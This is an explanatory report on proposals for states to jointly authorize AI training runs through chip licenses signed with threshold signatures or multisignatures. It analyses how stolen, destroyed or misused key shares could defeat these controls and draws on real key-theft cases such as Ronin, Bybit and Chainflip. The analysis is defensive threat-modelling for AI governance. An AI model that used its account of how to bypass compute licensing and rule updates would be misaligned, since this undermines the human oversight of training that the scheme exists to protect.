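# Theft, leakage and refresh of state-held key shares for authorizing AI training

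## How states would jointly authorize an AI training run

Joint authorization of AI training, which much of the literature calls multiparty control, is a proposed way for several states to govern the largest AI training runs together. The specialized chips in a data center would carry out such a run only after a set number of states had approved it, each using its own cryptographic secret. No state could start a run alone. Depending on how many approvals the chips require, one state or a few acting together could also block a run by declining to sign. Nobody has built such a system. The existing work consists of a handful of papers since 2024, some circuit-level designs, and much older cryptography research on how several parties can share the power to sign.

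The proposals focus on chips because chips are scarce and hard to copy, unlike data and algorithms. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) cites an estimate that high-end data-center AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. A few companies dominate their design and manufacture. A rule built into those chips could cover most frontier training without affecting phones and laptops.

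Joint authorization would rely on digital signatures. A signer keeps a private key, a very large secret number, and publishes a matching public key. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature on a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message, but producing a signature requires the private key. Many ordinary devices already check signatures when they start up, using a feature called Secure Boot to run only firmware signed by the manufacturer.

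### From request to license

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a circuit-level design for how a chip requests and receives approval to run. Thousands of small "security blocks" are spread across each AI chip. Each block performs a minor task that the chip needs, such as adding numbers or routing a data packet, and stops when its stored allowance of computing work runs out. To get more, the block generates a nonce, a number it uses only once, and the chip's owner sends the nonce to whoever has authority over the chip. The authorizer signs a message tied to that nonce and sends back the signed message, called the license. If the signature is valid, the block adds to its allowance. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so Petrie calculates that 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip with 80 billion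 transistors.

O'Gara and colleagues describe much the same exchange. In their version, each license permits a set amount of work and can be limited to a single chip. When its license runs out, a chip either shuts down or runs at a reduced speed.

Both designs make the chip wait for a license, because its owner controls everything that reaches it and could block a stop command. But the owner wants to deliver a license, and can do so by any route, including on a storage device carried into a data center with no internet connection.

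The chip checks whether a license is valid using a public key, or a list of public keys, called the trust anchor. Petrie would hardwire the trust anchor into the circuit at manufacture, in memory that nobody can rewrite afterwards. The authorizer keeps the private key off the chip. Petrie counts this as a strength of the main design, because an attacker who takes a chip apart finds no secret in it. The authorizers therefore hold all the secrets worth stealing.

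A license like Petrie's permits a certain amount of computing for any purpose. Approving a particular training run requires hardware that can inspect the chip's workload. A three-part series commissioned by the British research funder ARIA proposes such hardware, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs). The first part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), proposes placing an auditable "guarantee processor" between the AI chip and the outside world, with both inside a tamper-proof enclosure. This processor can read the data and instructions that pass in and out.

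A chip's guarantee processor still has to work out whether the chip belongs to a large run, since a frontier training run spreads over many thousands of chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the second part of the series, sketches a running count for this purpose. Each guarantee processor logs the number of operations performed by every chip whose results have fed into its own, and attaches the log to any data it sends. The receiving processor keeps the highest count for each source, which avoids counting the same work twice. Even for a million chips, the log would be roughly 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that such chips already exchange. A processor with this log could halt a run at a set size until a license arrived.

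### Where the idea came from and how far it has got

The proposal goes back to Sastry and colleagues (2024), who in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* considered giving several parties votes or vetoes over training runs. The chips would execute a run only if every required party had signed for it. Sastry and colleagues warned that vetoes can stall progress, including progress toward the veto-holders' own goals. Voters would also need to know enough about a run to judge it, and some of those details are commercially or personally sensitive. To protect such details, Sastry and colleagues thought zero-knowledge proofs were worth researching, since these convince someone that a claim is true without revealing the data behind it.

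*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes making the mechanism part of a treaty, the "Secure Chips Agreement". Modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the agreement would let states import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their domestic AI regulation. In the third of its four phases, member states would require hardware features on the chips, including multiparty control, under which the chips start a workload only after all parties have cryptographically approved it. Belfield calls this "akin to distributing a veto" and also intends it to counter smuggling, since a diverted chip is of little use without the approvals.

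The flexHEG reports make unanimity optional. Petrie and colleagues would let a license require signatures from all or a majority of a set of governments, and they mention signing for one specific training run as an alternative to licensing a chip for general use. They also describe a setting where a license from any one of several governments is enough. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the third part of the series, explain that an owner's chips could then be disabled only if all of those governments refused to issue a license. This protects owners against a hostile government but does not make a training run depend on joint consent.

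Aarne and Petrie also see a danger in requiring consent for changes to the chips' rules. If one state secretly finds a flaw that lets it compromise a very large number of devices, and it can block any change to the rules by withholding its signature, it may become the only state the rules do not bind. They think this possibility alone could make such an agreement unacceptable to many key states.

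In the off-switch paper, Petrie arrives at joint approval from the side of security. Who should authorize chips is out of scope there, beyond a note that it might be domestic regulators or the members of an international agreement. But the list of attacks includes theft of the authorization key, which would give the thief unlimited valid licenses, and the first countermeasure is a quorum: several independent parties who must cooperate before anyone can use the keys. So the arrangement that Belfield wants for dividing political power is also, for Petrie, a way of protecting a secret. (A quorum here means the number *m* of the *n* participating states whose approval the chips require, often written *m*-of-*n*.)

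Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and rated each as currently deployable, near-term, requiring R&D, or speculative. Multiparty control of training runs received the lowest rating, speculative, which Ansari reserves for concepts without a clear path to implementation. No prototype existed as of that review, in April 2026. Among the major open questions, Ansari lists the architecture for managing the keys, how the system should handle a signatory who does not respond, how to choose the signatories, and how much delay the approvals would add. O'Gara and colleagues had also left the issuing of licenses by several parties for further research.

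The rating is one author's reading of the published literature, and where sources disagreed about a mechanism's readiness, Ansari took the more cautious view. It applies to the whole arrangement, and some parts score better. Ansari rates hardware off-switches one step higher, at "requires R&D", and considers licensing that builds on the security hardware in existing commercial chips near-term if it doesn't have to withstand a determined state. Intel already sells a product that unlocks chip functions by license, and software that checks several signatures is routine. These examples suggest that the cryptography is easy and that the hard part is managing the keys, including who holds them and what happens when one leaks.

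Deployment would also take years. Petrie and Aarne guess that adding new hardware to all leading chip designs might take one to four years, and that older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of frontier AI development. On those figures, if a manufacturer started in late 2026, the transition would finish between 2030 and 2034.

### One key in several shares

A quorum of states can sign in two ways. In one, each state holds a share of a single private key.

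The method for making the pieces is Shamir's secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Take three states and a quorum of two, and let the secret be 7. All the arithmetic is modulo 11, meaning that only the remainder after division by 11 counts, so that 13 becomes 2. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random slope, say 3, and uses the line 7 + 3*x*. Each state receives the height of the line at one point:

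- State 1 (*x* = 1): 7 + 3 = 10
- State 2 (*x* = 2): 7 + 6 = 13, which becomes 2
- State 3 (*x* = 3): 7 + 9 = 16, which becomes 5

Two points determine a line, so any two states can use their shares to compute the line's value at *x* = 0, which is the secret. States 1 and 2 double state 1's share and subtract state 2's to get 2·10 − 2 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11. States 2 and 3 triple state 2's share and subtract twice state 3's to get 3·2 − 2·5 = −4, which is also 7 modulo 11.

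A single share reveals nothing about the secret. State 1 knows that the line has height 10 at *x* = 1, but exactly one line through that point matches each possible secret from 0 to 10, so State 1 has no reason to favor any of them. For a quorum of three, the line becomes a parabola, which takes three points to determine, and larger quorums use curves of higher degree. Real keys use a number of more than 70 digits in place of 11.

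If states combine their key shares to sign, whoever combines them then holds the entire key and can sign anything. A threshold signature avoids this by letting a quorum of states produce one signature, under one public key, without ever putting the private key back together.

The states can sign without assembling the key because the recovery formula is a sum, and each state can compute its own part. In a Schnorr signature, a standard type, the signer calculates *r* + *c*·*k*, where *k* is the private key, *r* is a fresh random number, and *c* is a number that anyone can derive from the message and some public values. Suppose *c* is 5. State 1 picks the random number 4 and computes 4 + 5·(2·10) = 104, which is 5 modulo 11. State 2 picks 3 and computes 3 + 5·(−2) = −7, which is 4. They add the results and get 9. A single signer with the key 7 and the random number 4 + 3 = 7 would have computed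 7 + 5·7 = 42, which is also 9. The two states exchanged only results masked by their random numbers, so neither learned the other's share, and neither computed the key. Real protocols add steps to stop participants from cheating. The states can also generate their shares jointly at the outset, so that no single party ever knows the key.

The chip receives an ordinary signature and checks it against one public key. Petrie's security blocks check a different type of signature, ECDSA. Threshold protocols also exist for ECDSA, although they are more complicated. So it seems his blocks could accept a jointly produced license with no change to the circuit, though he does not discuss this.

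### A whole key for each state

The alternative is a multisignature. Each state generates its own complete private key, the chip stores all the public keys, and the license carries a list of separate signatures. Sastry et al. and Belfield refer to multisignature protocols, but Petrie and Aarne write out the signature check in about twenty lines of pseudocode.

Their device first computes a hash of the message, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the message. It then checks the signatures one at a time, each against its signer's own public key. It skips any signer who is not on its list or whose valid signature it has already counted, so no state can count twice toward the quorum. It accepts the message once it has found *k* valid signatures, where *k* is the size of the quorum. Petrie and Aarne designed this procedure for updates to the guarantee processor's rules. Using it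 for training licenses is an inference, but a small one, because the procedure works the same way whatever the message contains.

The choice between the two kinds of signature affects how states can recover from a leaked secret. With a threshold signature, the states can replace their shares among themselves without changing the chips, because the public key stays the same. A multisignature has no common secret to refresh, so a state whose key leaks needs a new one, and the chips have to start trusting the new public key and stop trusting the old one. In Petrie and Aarne's design, an approved update can change the list of signers, but a list hardwired by the manufacturer, as in Petrie's security blocks, would stay fixed. A multisignature has the advantage of showing which states approved a license, which a threshold signature ordinarily does not.

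From here on, "key share" means the secret that one state holds under either arrangement, although in a multisignature that secret is a whole key. Under both arrangements, this secret contributes to a joint authorization but cannot produce one alone.

States have four main ways to limit the damage when key shares leak:

- Share refresh replaces all the shares with new ones for the same private key, so that old and new shares do not work together.
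- Key rotation replaces the private key itself, and with it the trust anchor in the chips.
- Revocation puts particular keys or licenses on a signed list of those that chips must no longer accept.
- A per-run key is a signing key that can authorize only one named training run.

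## What stolen key shares allow a thief to do

The harm from a theft depends mainly on whether the thief reaches the quorum. For example, a thief might collect key shares one at a time from five states with a quorum of three. A key share is a number on a device, so the thief can copy it without removing the owner's original.

### Fewer shares than the quorum

If the states use a threshold signature with a quorum of three or more, two stolen shares reveal nothing about the private key, just as a single share reveals nothing when the quorum is two. The thief can still try to compute the private key from the public key, as anyone can, but the two shares don't make that easier.

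The thief is still closer to the key, needing one more share instead of three. Stolen shares stay useful until the states refresh their shares, so an intelligence service could steal one this year and another in three years.

A participating state already holds one share legitimately, so it needs to steal only *m* − 1 more. That is two shares in the example, or one where the quorum is two. Two states working together need to steal only *m* − 2. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of how the two fields use each other's methods, notes that protocols of this kind assume the parties do not collude. In a treaty between rivals, the most likely thieves are presumably the members' intelligence services, so states choosing a quorum should probably judge its strength by the *m* − 1 shares a member would have to steal.

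With a multisignature, each state's secret is a whole key, so a thief who steals one can immediately sign as that state. One signature doesn't unlock anything by itself, but the chip counts it toward the quorum. Suppose a company asks for approval of a large run, two of the five states sign, and the other three refuse. A thief with one refusing state's key can supply the missing third signature, and the rejected run is approved.

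Half-finished approvals cause a similar problem in *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026), which describes a scheme for guarding digital assets. Each approval needs a signature and a one-time secret for a numbered slot, so stolen signing keys are normally not enough. But a member publishes its secret for a slot when it approves any message on that slot. If a thief has the signing keys of a quorum of members who have all published their secrets for a slot, the thief can reuse those secrets to approve a different message. The paper therefore advises freezing such slots as soon as anyone discovers a theft. By analogy, states that discover a stolen key should cancel every half-signed license.

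### A full quorum

With three shares, the thief can compute the private key and no longer needs the states. Refreshing the shares after that doesn't help, because it leaves the key unchanged. With a multisignature, a thief with three stolen keys can produce a list of signatures that every chip will accept.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes an early licensing scheme in which each license is a small file containing a chip's identity number, an allowance of clock cycles, and a license number. The chip checks that the license is meant for it, that the license number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is reasonable (not negative, for example), and that the signature is valid. A thief with the signing key could fill in every field. Petrie's sample license allows a million billion clock cycles, or about a week of work for a chip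 that runs at 1.7 billion cycles a second. The thief could write hundreds of these in advance, or perhaps a single license that outlasts the chip, if the firmware accepts so large an allowance.

Petrie's later off-switch design restricts a thief more, because each license has to match a nonce generated by a security block. The thief can't prepare licenses in advance and has to keep signing. In one calculation, Petrie assumes 1,000 blocks per chip and two licenses per block per day. At that rate, 10,000 chips would need 20 million signatures a day, or about 230 a second. A thief who has copied the key onto a server could easily keep up. But some intruders might only manage to send requests to the devices that hold the shares, without extracting the shares themselves. For that to continue, three states would have to overlook millions of extra requests every day. This suggests that devices that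 never release their keys would help even when an intruder gets in.

The owners of the stolen shares may not notice the theft, because their shares still work and the forged licenses go only to the thief's chips. A forged threshold signature looks exactly like a genuine one, since the same key produced both. A forged multisignature shows whose keys the thief used, but only if someone finds a copy. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) proposes having many independent witnesses also sign every statement, which would make it impractical to keep forgeries secret.

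*Resourced Authority* (2026), a model of how stakeholders might govern deployed AI agents through compute licenses, concludes that whoever holds the signing key is the governing authority. Its design also builds a maximum allowance into the chip that no license can exceed, which could slow a thief down. A thief would have to change the chip's rules to get past such a limit.

### The power to change the rules, or to keep old ones

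A thief who can sign new rules for the guarantee processor could remove the limit on training runs or the license requirement. They could also replace the states' public keys with their own, possibly before the states noticed the theft. *Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI)* (2019) describes this danger for digital identities.

In the basic flexHEG configuration, every approver (a major state or group of states) must sign a rule change. To forge one, an outsider would have to steal from every approver, and a member would have to steal from all the others. A thief would therefore first check whether another action would achieve the same goal with fewer signatures.

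In Petrie's 2024 scheme, a thief needs only the manufacturer's signing key to bypass the regulator. The chip reads the regulator's public key from its firmware and trusts any firmware the manufacturer has signed, so the thief could install firmware that trusts a different regulator or skips the license check. Requiring signatures from more states would not prevent this. Petrie warns that an attacker could steal the manufacturer's key or get an employee to insert a backdoor.

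In Aarne and Petrie's configuration, each set of rules expires after a fixed time, such as three months, so that owners have to install the latest version. Any approver can therefore threaten to withhold its signature from the next version and let all the chips lock down. To weaken that threat, they let a smaller group of approvers extend the current rules. This might be a majority or, in the simplest version, any single approver.

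An approver could abuse its ability to extend existing rules. If new evidence of danger led all the approvers to sign stricter rules, one of them could also secretly sign an extension of the old rules and keep using them in some of its data centers. The chips there could not detect that stricter rules exist.

Aarne and Petrie are concerned here with dishonest approvers, but a thief could do the same thing. If one signature is enough to extend the old rules, a thief needs only one share and can steal it from whichever approver guards its share worst. A dishonest approver already has a share, so it doesn't need to steal any. If two of three approvers must sign, an outsider has to steal two shares and a dishonest approver has to steal one. A thief would often want nothing more than to keep the old rules. For example, if the approvers have just lowered the size limit for training runs, keeping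 the old limit allows the runs they meant to stop.

The trick resembles a freeze attack, which *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) describes as continuing to serve an outdated program with known flaws in place of the security update. The Update Framework, a widely cited design for protecting software updates, guards against this. According to *ASSURED* (2018), it divides signing among several roles, each with its own keys and threshold, and keeps the most powerful keys offline. Different quorums for different actions are therefore normal. In flexHEG, though, an extension sounds like routine maintenance but can cancel a unanimous decision, which is a reason to give it a higher quorum than a routine action would need.

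One remedy Aarne and Petrie suggest is to keep each approver's key inside a guarantee processor that puts a serial number on everything it signs, so that an approver could not secretly sign two conflicting versions. A thief who had extracted the key could still do this by signing without the device and choosing any serial number.

Operating licenses can have a low quorum too. If a license from any one of several governments is enough, a thief can unlock the chips by stealing one government's key, and each government that joins adds another target.

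### Chips and concealment

Forged licenses are useless without chips to use them on. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, define large-scale use as thousands of AI chips working for several months. Petrie's off-switch is likewise meant to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more. Because the nonces come from the chips, the thief must possess the chips or work with someone who does.

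The thief also has to hide the run. Baker and colleagues list six ways of checking compliance, including monitoring devices attached to the chips, interviews with staff, whistleblower programs and national intelligence. In a declared data center, inspectors could add up the reported work and compare it with what the chips can do, and a forged license would not explain a discrepancy.

A state could use a stolen quorum of key shares to train AI at undeclared sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect a state that is secretly violating an agreement to spread its training over many sites, each with perhaps 5,000 chips. They think secret data centers may be hard to detect and would rather track chips from the factory onward. Aarne and Petrie worry that a government could report some chips as lost and move them to a secret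 site. They suggest denying licenses to missing chips so that other states can stop worrying about them. But a state with a stolen quorum could license the "lost" chips itself, and they would work as well as any others.

A state seems the most capable user of a stolen quorum. It has spies, can hide a building, and already holds one share if it belongs to the agreement. The main adversary in Petrie's off-switch paper is a non-state group, such as a clandestine project with a budget of $1 billion, that tries to unlock chips by attacking the hardware. Petrie treats states as a harder case. His design makes hardware attacks slow because the attacker has to defeat thousands of security blocks on every chip. A stolen quorum opens all of them at once, so the keys become a more attractive target as the hardware gets harder to tamper with.

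A company might already have enough chips and a license for smaller runs, so it would need the stolen quorum only to train beyond its approved limit. It would have difficulty keeping the run secret, because hundreds of people may work on a frontier run and any of them could report it.

A smuggling network doesn't need to train anything, because it can sell working chips. O'Gara and colleagues present licensing partly as a way to make stolen and diverted chips less useful. Ansari cites a design from the research organization RAND in which a chip falls to 1% of its performance when its license expires. A smuggler could restore full performance with a forged license. But buyers would keep coming back for new licenses, and each customer would increase the network's risk of exposure.

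### Destroyed shares and misled signers

An attacker may want to stop other people's chips instead of running its own. Signing requires *m* shares, so the attacker has to destroy *n* − *m* + 1 of them. Raising the quorum therefore makes forgery harder but makes this attack easier. With five states and a quorum of three, either attack takes three shares. If all five states must sign, a forger needs five shares, but the loss of any one stops all signing. With a quorum of two, a forger needs only two shares, but an attacker who wants to stop signing has to destroy four.

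Petrie warns that chips would be permanently disabled if an attacker destroyed all the keys that can license them. The chips would keep working until their current licenses expired, which Petrie suggests should take days, to leave time for repairing a broken connection. He also recommends keeping several encrypted backups of the keys in different places, which protects against destruction but gives a thief more copies to steal.

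An attacker could also combine theft with destruction. Someone who copied three of the five shares and then destroyed the originals and their backups would be the only party still able to license the chips, because the two remaining shares fall short of the three required. The published designs do not discuss this case, but it looks worse than either theft or destruction alone.

Coercion and deception differ from theft because no secret leaks. An official who signs under threat, or who has been told that a weapons project is a weather model, still produces a valid signature, and their share remains safe. The harm is limited to what that signature permits. In Petrie's off-switch design, a license permits one allowance of computing work, but a misled official's signature on new rules could have effects for months. Petrie's list of attacks on the licensing system includes the theft and deletion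 of keys but not the deception of signers. Better cryptography would not help much, because the signers need to know what they are approving, and Sastry and colleagues had already warned that the relevant details may be too sensitive to share.

A state can also withhold its signature. This stops the chips, as destroying its share would, but they can resume as soon as it signs.

The table sets out these cases. Most of the entries on recovery are inferences from the designs, since no such system exists.

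| Event | Immediate effect | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|
| Thief copies fewer than *m* threshold shares | No forged license, but fewer shares left to steal | Yes, if the states refresh their shares before the thief reaches *m* |
| Thief copies fewer than *m* multisignature keys | Thief can add those states' signatures to a license that others have signed | Yes, once the chips stop trusting the stolen keys |
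| Thief copies a quorum for licenses | Unlimited valid licenses | Only for the future, by changing which keys the chips trust; a model already trained remains |
| Thief copies enough shares to extend old rules | Superseded rules stay in force on chips without the update | Partly; the extension expires, but the thief can sign another until the chips stop trusting the stolen keys |
| Thief copies every share needed for new rules | Chips obey rules of the thief's choosing | Probably not on chips that the thief controls |
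| Attacker destroys more than *n* − *m* shares | Chips stop when their current licenses run out | Yes, from backups; without them, not on chips with a hardwired trust anchor |
| Signer acts under threat or deception | One valid license or rule change | The license runs out, but a model already trained remains |
| Enough states withhold their signatures | Chips stop when their current licenses run out | Yes, as soon as enough states sign |

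### Nvidia's objection

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, argues that nobody should build such controls. Its August 2025 statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, calls built-in kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and a single point of failure. A flaw in the hardware would also be permanent. Nvidia cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993, which gave the government access through deposited keys. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip, and Nvidia says that the existence of government access alone undermined users' confidence.

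Nvidia had commercial reasons to say so. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports that a Chinese regulator had recently summoned the company over alleged security risks in its chips, and names David Reber Jr., Nvidia's chief security officer, as the statement's author. The argument still deserves an answer. Part of it concerns secret controls, and a published licensing scheme would not be secret, but the keys to a publicly known control can also be worth stealing.

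Petrie's off-switch paper doesn't mention the statement, but its countermeasures address it. Requiring a quorum means no single theft is enough. Each party can keep its key in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that signs without releasing the key. Different batches of chips can also have different keys, so one stolen key doesn't unlock them all.

Splitting the licensing key into shares is a fairly good answer to the objection that a single theft could defeat the system, provided that the parties holding the shares are independent and no other key can unlock the same chips. Nvidia's chips already depend on guarded secrets. The H100 starts only with firmware that passes a signature check, so the theft of a firmware-signing key would be serious even without licensing. Someone who stole the licensing keys could run their chips without permission, as all AI chips run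 today, but the theft would create a new danger because everyone else would still be bound by the rules.

The reply is weaker on disablement. A licensing scheme would let an attacker stop the world's AI chips by destroying a few secrets, which no attacker can do today. Ansari reports a related political worry, that many states would not accept anyone else holding a remote-disable power. Some proposals would divide that power among several states, but Ansari found none worked out in detail. Dividing it also does little against sabotage if the quorum is high, because an attacker could shut the system down at any state whose signature is indispensable.

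## How guarded keys and key shares have been stolen

Splitting a licensing key among states helps only if a thief has to defeat the holders one by one. No state has yet held a share of an AI authorization key, so the best evidence comes from other guarded keys. Armed forces have long protected secret keys against foreign spies. Cryptocurrency companies use the same threshold signatures and multisignatures that the AI proposals would need, and anyone who collects a quorum of their keys can take the money. Neither case is a close match. For example, many cryptocurrency firms keep keys on internet-connected machines, while a state could keep its share offline in a guarded building. The claims below about AI authorization are inferences from these cases.

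### The Navy's key custodian

John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, sold the Navy's code keys to the Soviet Union. For part of that time he was a crypto custodian in Norfolk, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *On This Date in History* calendar (2024), so guarding such material was his job. His ring delivered secrets for more than 17 years, according to ClearanceJobs (2022), and the CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case* reports that the Soviets could decipher secure Navy communications from 1967 to 1984. One custodian could copy the keys alone because no quorum was required.

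In January 1968 North Korea captured the spy ship *Pueblo*, and with it the KW-7, the code machine that US forces used most. The U.S. Naval Institute reports that the armed services thought this loss was tolerable because they assumed nobody could read the traffic without the key lists, which gave the machine's settings. The Navy had prepared for the loss of a machine, but Walker was selling the key lists. Petrie's off-switch keeps no secret on the chip, so its security likewise depends entirely on the people who guard the keys.

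Frequent key changes didn't help either, because Walker was a custodian and the Navy gave him the new settings. An official who guards a state's key share would likewise have access to it after every refresh.

Walker's retirement in 1976 should have ended his access, but he had already recruited Jerry Whitworth, a friend and Navy communications specialist, and he later brought in his brother and his son. The Navy never caught them through its own controls. Walker's estranged wife telephoned the FBI in November 1984, according to FBI Studies (2015), and the FBI arrested him the following May. Asked how he had lasted so long, Walker said that "KMart has better security than the Navy", as quoted in The Independent. The KGB had paid him about $1 million. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger concluded that the spying had given Moscow access to weapons and sensor data and naval tactics, according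 to USNI News (2014).

US rules for top-secret key material now require two-person integrity. Two authorized people must be present whenever anyone handles the material, and the safe has two locks so that neither can open it alone. This would have stopped Walker from acting alone at his own safe. It wouldn't stop two custodians who work together. Walker recruited three people, but to get around the rule he would have needed one of them assigned to the same safe.

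### Nine keys, but one company with four of them

Ronin is a blockchain network that the company Sky Mavis built for a video game. Its bridge holds customers' money while they move it between Ronin and another blockchain. Nine computers called validators checked the bridge's transactions, each with its own signing key, and the bridge released funds when five of them had signed. On March 23, 2022, attackers with five of the keys took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million units of a dollar-backed token, according to Ronin's *Community Alert*. The stolen funds were worth about $600 million, and the FBI later attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, hackers who work for North Korea.

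The bridge needed signatures from five of its nine keys. Sky Mavis held four, so breaking into that one company gave the attackers four of the five signatures. The fifth came from Axie DAO, a separate organization. According to ITPro's *Cyber attackers' NFT blockchain heist nets hundreds of millions in stolen cryptocurrency*, Sky Mavis had received access to Axie DAO's validator the previous November, when the two were working together. Most of that access ended a month later, but the attackers used what remained, so one company's systems were enough to supply all five signatures.

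The theft went unnoticed for six days, until a customer complained of being unable to withdraw 5,000 ether. Sky Mavis raised the number of signatures required and planned to expand from nine validators to 21 within three months and eventually to more than 100, according to The Block's *Sky Mavis plans to become a 'zero-trust organization'* (2022). Adding validators improves security only if different organizations run them.

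A treaty would presumably give each state one share, so no member would openly hold four. The leftover signing access is more worrying. A small state with no agency able to run a signing device might ask an ally or a contractor to host it, perhaps only for the first year. Drafters who want five independent approvals should count the organizations a thief would have to break into, and set an end date for any permission to sign on another state's behalf.

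### Signers who approved the wrong thing

Thieves robbed the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025 without stealing any of its signing keys. Bybit kept the money in a multisignature wallet made by a company called Safe, and several people had to approve each transaction. They all used the same Safe web interface, which the attackers had altered. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) describes how the signers, believing they were approving routine transactions, approved a replacement for the code that controlled the wallet. The new code gave the attackers control of the wallet. They took about $1.5 billion, and Bybit noticed the same day.

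Trail of Bits, a security firm, points to the altered interface and to "blind signing", in which the signer's device doesn't display what the transaction will do. Investigators found no compromise of Bybit's own systems. DL News reports that the attack began on a developer's machine at Safe, which afterwards rebuilt its infrastructure and replaced all its credentials. Changpeng Zhao, the former head of the rival exchange Binance, asked how the final check on the signing devices had failed for several people at once. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* quotes him asking whether they had signed blind or did "not verify properly". Either way, the extra signers added little protection because they were all shown the same false information.

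A rule change for AI chips could go wrong in much the same way. Officials in five capitals might each see a three-month extension on their screens and approve it, while the message they sign installs new rules. Each state could protect itself by decoding the message with software it had written or checked, on a device whose display doesn't come from a shared supplier.

Fifteen companies guard the bitcoin held by Liquid, a network for moving bitcoin between exchanges, and 11 must sign to release any. On September 6, 2026, someone exploited a software bug to create more than 4,000 Liquid tokens with no bitcoin behind them, then asked to exchange them for real bitcoin. The members' hardware security modules signed the request automatically because it looked legitimate, according to Finance.ua's *«Хороші хакери» вивели майже всі резерви Liquid Network на $320 млн* (2026). About $320 million left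 the reserve, though Liquid said that nobody had stolen a key. The people who took the bitcoin called themselves "white hats" (well-intentioned hackers) and returned 3,400 bitcoin but kept about $47 million worth, as 24 Канал's *Новий злам поставив під сумнів готовність крипторинку до великих фінансів* (2026) reports.

Liquid also had an emergency procedure that required two of three backup keys and a wait of roughly 56 days, but the ordinary procedure was enough to make the withdrawal. Protos' *How 4,000 BTC walked out of Blockstream's Liquid Network* reports that the public code for the signing machines had not changed since April 2024. It also reports that one federation member, mempool.space, rejected the block of transactions that contained the withdrawal, while Blockstream, the company that develops Liquid, accepted it. If more of the signers had rejected the block, the withdrawal might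 have failed.

A licensing scheme could resemble Liquid more than Bybit. Petrie's off-switch would need millions of signatures a day, far too many for officials to read. The states' modules would sign whatever passed their software's checks, and if every state ran the same software, one bug would lead them all to sign requests they should reject. Approvals for named training runs would be much rarer, so people could examine each one.

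### One weakness in every holder's equipment

The theft at Chainflip is probably the most useful of the 2026 thefts for learning about key shares. Chainflip, an exchange for swapping one cryptocurrency for another, had adopted much of what a cautious designer would recommend. It protected its vault with threshold signatures, dividing each key among 150 validators, requiring 100 of them to sign, and replacing the key every three days, according to The Block's *Chainflip's FLIP drops 34% after attacker drains $4.86 million from vault* (2026).

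On November 21 an attacker took about $12.6 million from Chainflip's Bitcoin and Ethereum vaults. Its *Incident Report* (2026) attributes the theft to stolen validator key shares, which the attacker used to produce valid signatures outside the network. Chainflip had last replaced the key about two and a half days earlier. Old shares would not have worked with the new key, so the attacker apparently collected some 100 shares in that time.

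The theft was so fast that 100 separate break-ins seem unlikely. Coinzeitung's *Chainflip-Hack traf auch Bitcoin-Tresor* summarizes Chainflip's explanation, parts of which remain unconfirmed. The attacker registered as a validator with the minimum deposit and never joined the active group, but registration alone allowed connections to the active validators' machines. Chainflip suspects that a flaw in a third-party networking library then exposed the shares stored there. So the holders were different organizations, but they ran the same software and accepted connections from a stranger.

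A warning followed the first Bitcoin withdrawal but didn't escalate automatically. Chainflip later replaced the keys, suspended trading and released a fix, which every active validator had installed by November 23. The Block had noticed another 10.5 bitcoin leaving an old vault address about two hours after the suspension, and suggested that Chainflip might be moving the money to safety. The company's report lists a second stolen sum of almost exactly that size. If this was the same money, the attacker was still using the old key after Chainflip had replaced it, and observers mistook the theft for a rescue by Chainflip because the signature was valid.

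Six months earlier, thieves had taken about $10.8 million from THORChain, a similar exchange. The suspected cause there is a flaw in the signing protocol itself. Blockworks reports that the researcher known as Banteg showed how a dishonest participant might piece together the whole key by watching which signing attempts succeed and which fail. Other researchers had already published this type of flaw, and fixes had existed for nearly three years, but THORChain's software never included them. Banteg stresses that this doesn't prove how the theft happened. In its own report, THORChain says it had long planned to move to a newer protocol, but standard versions couldn't identify a participant who makes signing fail, which it needed. It hired a firm in November 2025 to add that feature.

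If a protocol had this flaw, a member state might be able to learn the key by taking part in enough signings, without stealing any shares from the others.

Keeping shares in tamper-resistant hardware, as Petrie recommends, is the obvious response to Chainflip, but these devices can also share a flaw. *EUCLEAK* (2024), by Thomas Roche of the French security firm NinjaLab, showed that Infineon security chips leaked information about their private keys while computing ECDSA signatures, the type that Petrie's security blocks check. Many products use these chips, including the YubiKey, a popular login device. The weakness had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 certification evaluations at the highest levels. An attacker needs the device in hand and specialized equipment, so a guarded vault would still protect well against outsiders, but less well against a custodian. Infineon corrected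 its software, but YubiKeys already sold can't receive the correction, so their owners have to replace them. Roche demonstrated the attack in a laboratory, and no known theft has used it.

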